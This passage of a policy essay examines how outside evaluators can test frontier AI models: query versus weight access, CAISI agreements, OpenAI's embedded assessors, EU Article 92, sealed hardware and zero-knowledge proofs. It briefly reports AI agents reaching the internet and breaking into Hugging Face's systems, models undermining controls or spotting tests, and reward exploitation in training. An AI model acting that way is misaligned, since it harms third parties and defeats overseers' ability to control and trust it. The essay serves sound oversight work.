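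Some people who study or carry out audits think query access is more useful than this suggests. In *black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, whose company audits algorithms from the outside, wrote that she was "not very impressed" by the paper she was responding to. She attributed it to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. She has a point for many audits. If the question is whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the evidence is the tool's decisions, which an auditor can collect by sending in applications.

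*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least query access, because it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and lets the auditor test new situations before they arise. It also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor is served the same system as customers and the system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Neither condition is certain for a frontier model.

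The most serious technical objection is that white-box tools are immature. Casper and colleagues admit that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is imperfect, that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly, and that some of the best attacks on language models are prompts written by people. AuditBench, published two years later, supports the objection. But the immaturity of interpretability doesn't count against retraining, which requires no understanding of the model's insides. In Che's experiments, retraining recovered knowledge that no prompt attack could find. So the case for white-box access is currently stronger for measuring dangerous abilities than for discovering unknown motives.

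Developers' main objection is the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its design. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its classifiers will learn how to get past its safeguards, and notes on how to do so would be useful to an attacker. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

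Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that make them liable for disclosure. Developers already trust their own employees with these secrets, and employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would justify access to the model's internals.

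The weights can also stay on the developer's servers, because an evaluator could send the analysis to the model and get back only the results. This reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it, since someone who received the right combination of internal values might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Forbidding copying is therefore not enough. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests, with a process for resolving disputes.

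## Arrangements that give evaluators part of the control back

A government evaluator that can't get a model's weights can still ask for better terms than an ordinary customer gets, and CAISI has done so since 2024.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI under which the institute would receive access to major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

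Under its agreements with CAISI, the developer keeps the model but often gives CAISI a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The findings go to the developer and the government, and the developer decides whether to fix anything.

Early access gives CAISI a chance to find a fault before the public gets the model, but it doesn't give CAISI custody of the model. A developer may keep changing it until the day of release, and CAISI has no file to compare with the version customers eventually use.

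The agreements also cover testing in classified environments, which could restore some secrecy to the test questions. If a developer installs its model inside a government site, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, the questions can stay on government machines. NIST hasn't explained whether the classified tests work that way or over a secure connection to the developer.

Isolation is harder to recover because testing through an API requires a connection to the developer. Agent tests also require keeping the model's tools away from other people's computers. In August 2026, OpenAI described incidents during outside tests of its models' hacking skills. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could look for tools as a real attacker would, and it ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to run its test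 offline, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet. An evaluator who receives a model without safeguards also takes on part of the developer's job of containing it.

### What CAISI still publishes

NIST publishes every fingerprint result under the developer's name, but outsiders learn much less about CAISI's tests of closed models, and they may have learned even less since June 2026.

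The original report of a halt is a Wall Street Journal story from that month, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its anonymous sources, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI went on evaluating models internally. Officials also told it to take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and called the AI agenda an effort of the whole government, but did not confirm or deny the halt.

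Later events mostly fit the story. The Associated Press also found in November that the centre had stopped publishing. It added that Congress had started asking why in August, and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, a month after the order. Perhaps the halt didn't apply to Chinese open-weight models, or officials made an exception.

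The centre is publishing guidance on methods again. On 24 November, it opened a draft guideline, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra help that a system gives its users, for example in planning an attack. It is still unclear whether the centre may publish new assessments of closed models.

### The federal framework for cyber tests

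EO 14409, the executive order behind the halt, also set up a new test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for judging whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. CBS News reported in September that the government had not published the framework.

The order is public, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its procedure. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure.

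Thirty days would be a large improvement on the week or less that UK AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government secrecy rules should also protect the test questions well, as long as the model runs inside a classified site. If the agencies have to send the questions to the developer, they again have to rely on its promises to protect them.

The federation mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but points out that these centres already have secure buildings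 and contracts with the Defense Department.

In NIST's fingerprint tests, the images are secret, but anyone can read the rules, the scores and the checksums. With the cyber framework, the threshold is secret too. If the government also keeps the results secret, a hospital considering buying a model won't know whether the model passed, failed or was never tested.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Some outsiders now work inside the developer's offices. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two staff members of the non-profit METR and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. METR tests what AI agents can do and how they might escape control. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team first had two days on site, and return visits brought the total to six. It had so much material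 that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it rated well below that of human researchers.

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Each will look mainly at alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, or at the safeguards around the model.

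| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
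| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can also teach it to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. This is one reason to examine the training as well as the finished model.

The assessors get materials they could not obtain by querying the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo can compare checkpoints to see whether an unwanted behavior appeared at a particular stage. Transluce can search the models' raw reasoning for remarks that a scenario seems artificial. It will also see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

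Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks.

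Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters more because, if OpenAI decides that a model is too dangerous to release, the public won't read what Transluce found in it. The board committee will receive the full report.

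Apollo has similar terms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits as essential to the pilot. This right lets readers give a conclusion less weight when some of the evidence is missing.

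Critics compare these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from reporting problems.

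OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. The terms fall well short of the September promise, but they let assessors learn far more than an outsider could from an endpoint. Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI, took the harshest view.

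Payment is a smaller concern than control over access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that METR takes no money for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free tokens. A developer can still choose not to invite an assessor back, which gives an assessor who depends on access for its research a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

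It is unclear whether any outside evaluator has started work at Anthropic under its own pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by independent board members by 31 January 2027. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as with financial audits, so the auditor's independence will depend largely on the contract.

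The assessors at OpenAI cannot replace a referee. They won't hold a copy of any model, and if they run their own tests on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI will be able to read the questions. Each has a different task at one company, so nobody can use their results to rank models. But an assessor, unlike an outsider, could easily watch an engineer compute a checksum of the weights on the servers that answer customers. If the assessor published the checksum, later assessors could use it to check whether the weights were the same. None of the terms the assessors have described includes this.

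### The European Commission's power to demand access

All of the American arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, lets the European Commission demand access. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer has not supplied enough information to judge whether it is complying with the law, or when the office is investigating systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The most likely trigger for a systemic-risk investigation is a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

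Under Article 92 the Commission may request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's internal tests and safeguards.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has since requested access to a model under Article 92.

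The article names source code but not weights, which is almost the reverse of what a fingerprint company gives NIST. The source code describes the calculation and perhaps the training method, but evaluators can't run the model without the weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers the weights, or a session in which its experts retrain the model on the developer's servers. A developer would probably object, and the EU's courts might have to decide.

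How much control the Commission regains therefore depends on the access it requests. If it asks only for an API key, the developer holds the model and sees the test, as with any other customer. If it obtained the weights and ran them itself, it could have all five guarantees. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

A developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other can also use confidential computing, which hides each side's files from the other. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory, including the model's weights and the test questions. Some processors and accelerators can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the server's owner can't read.

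Suppose that CAISI has 600 secret questions and a developer has secret weights. The test would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a test program. It loads the weights, asks the questions, grades the answers and prints a score. Each side reads the source code and builds the program itself, and they confirm that both copies have the same checksum.
2. A server starts the program in the protected area. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so other software on the machine sees only scrambled data.
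3. The chip computes a checksum of the code it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is an attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the measurement with the checksum from step 1. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts its weights, over a connection that ends inside the protected area. CAISI does the same for its questions.
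5. The program decrypts both files, runs the test and prints the score, with a checksum of the weights and another of the questions. The chip signs this output too.

If someone changed the program to log the questions, the measurement would change and CAISI wouldn't send its key. The developer and CAISI both learn the score. CAISI also learns the checksum of the weights that produced it, but it can't read the weights, and the developer can't see the questions.

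CAISI would probably want the transcripts as well, to look for leaked answers and faults in the test. Developers might worry that the transcripts would contain the model's reasoning, which they hide partly because a rival could train on it. A less realistic worry is that a dishonest test program could smuggle out the weights in the text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, so the 43 million tokens that a model might write on CTF-Archive could carry about 90 megabytes, less than one ten-thousandth of the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

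The protection slows the model only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues (not the group behind the rank test) compared NVIDIA's H100 accelerators with the protection on and off. The slowdown was below 7% for most queries to a language model and close to zero with larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the accelerator, and a large model spends most of its time calculating. A 7% slowdown would add about ten hours to a six-day test and about $500 to the $7,000 rental. A model that needs sixteen accelerators must also have protected links between them, which could slow the test further.

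In 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues turned these steps into *Attestable Audits*, a procedure for auditing AI models. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in a trusted execution environment. This is good evidence that an auditor and a developer can keep their files from each other and still agree on a score. But Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so nobody had a real secret to protect, and its commonly tested versions have far fewer than a trillion parameters.

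Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. Neither this partnership nor *Attestable Audits* is a test of a closed frontier model.

The evaluator and the developer both still have to trust the chip maker, which could sign a false attestation or build in a way to read the memory. For models on NVIDIA's chips, the chip maker is at least a different company from the developer. Google runs Gemini on chips it designs, so an evaluator who accepted an attestation from those chips would be trusting the developer of the model being tested.

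Researchers have also broken these protections many times. Some attacks infer secrets from how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program uses. Others exploit faults in the chip's software, which manufacturers fix with updates. An attestation includes the version of that software, so either side can refuse a machine that is out of date. Physical attacks are the hardest to rule out. In 2025, several academic teams recovered secret keys from protected servers by attaching cheap devices between the processor and its memory. A developer would therefore have reason not to send its weights to a machine in the evaluator's building, and the evaluator would have the same reason to avoid the developer's data centre. The two sides could put the server in a third party's building, under a guard that both accept.

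Sealed hardware comes closer to NIST's fingerprint test than any other arrangement in which the developer keeps the weights secret. The program can run without a network connection, and every entrant can use the same program on the same chips. The evaluator can make the calculation deterministic because no other customer's requests share the batch. Only custody is incomplete, because CAISI would know exactly which file it had tested but could not repeat the test in 2028 unless the developer released the key again.

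The score would also apply only to the file in the enclave, and a developer could submit one set of weights and serve another. To rule this out, the developer would have to serve customers from sealed hardware too, and let them check that the attested checksum matched that of the tested file. The checksum would then replace the missing reference copy.

### Proving a score with mathematics

In a cryptographic method that doesn't rely on a chip maker, the developer runs the test on its own servers and returns the answers with a proof that a particular model produced them. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights.

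The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and some random numbers. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that match it. The evaluator sends the questions. The developer runs the model and returns the answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the evaluator that weights matching the commitment give those answers and reveals nothing else about the weights.

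It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation faster than repeating it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is a simple shortcut for checking a product. To test whether A × B = C, the evaluator picks a random column of numbers *r* and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *r* is (1, 2), then B × *r* is (17, 23), and A × (17, 23) is (63, 143). C × *r* is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, C × *r* would be (63, 145), and the evaluator would know the claim was false.

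Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in full takes a trillion multiplications of single numbers, and the check takes 300 million. If each number in *r* is drawn from a range of about 2⁶¹ values, in the modular arithmetic that these proofs use, the chance that a wrong C passes is less than one in 10¹⁸.

An evaluator who ran these checks directly would need to know A, which contains the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the checks on the committed numbers without revealing them. The developer also has to prove the steps that aren't multiplications, and to convert the model's numbers to whole numbers, because these proofs don't work with ordinary rounding. The proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the one customers use, much as a one-byte version differs from a two-byte version.

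Producing the proof takes far more computation than answering the question. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The table below assumes that the 15 minutes covers a text of about 2,000 tokens and that proving time is proportional to the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Time to prove one text of 2,000 tokens |
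|---|---|
| 13 billion | 15 minutes |
| 70 billion | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 1.05 trillion | 20 hours |
| 10.5 trillion | 8 days |

At 20 hours each, proofs for 600 short chemistry answers would occupy one such machine for about 500 days. An agent conversation of 200,000 tokens is a hundred times longer than one of those answers, so a proof for each of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive would take about 84 days, and proofs for all of them about 65 years. These figures are probably too high, since many large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and a developer could use many machines and newer methods. Even so, proof times would have to fall enormously before anyone could prove a whole agent test.

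The evaluator could ask for fewer proofs. After the developer had committed to all 600 answers, the evaluator would choose 30 at random for it to prove. If the developer had used a better model for 60 of the answers, there would be about a 4% chance that none of those 60 was chosen. One machine would finish the 30 proofs in 25 days.

The two sides also have to fix the model's random numbers before the test. Otherwise the developer could generate a hundred answers to each question, keep the best one and still prove that its model wrote it.

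South, Camuto and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers publish proofs of this kind alongside their benchmark scores. Anyone could then check a proof years later, even if the developer had retired the model. The researchers had public test questions in mind, where the method works best. It does not help with secret questions, because the developer has to read each question to run the model and prove its answer.

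### The arrangements against the five guarantees

| Arrangement | Custody | Isolation | Secrecy | Repeatability | Equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's fingerprint test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI's agreements | No | No, except perhaps at classified sites | Depends on the developer's terms; better at classified sites | Only while the developer offers the model | Partly: same questions and token budget, different hardware |
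| Federal cyber framework | Not public | Not public | Probably, if the model runs at a classified site | Not public | Not public |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | No, but they can examine some checkpoints | No | No, for tests they run on OpenAI's machines | Only while OpenAI allows access | No |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Only if the Commission obtains the weights | Only if the Commission runs the model | Only if the Commission runs the model | For as long as access lasts | Possible, if the Commission tests several models alike |
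| Sealed hardware | Partly: a checksum, but no usable copy | Yes | Yes, if the chips are sound | Yes, if the developer releases its key again | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof | Partly: a commitment to the weights | Partly: no other model can supply the proven answers | No | Anyone can recheck the proof, but new questions need the developer | Partly: fixed model, no control over time or hardware |
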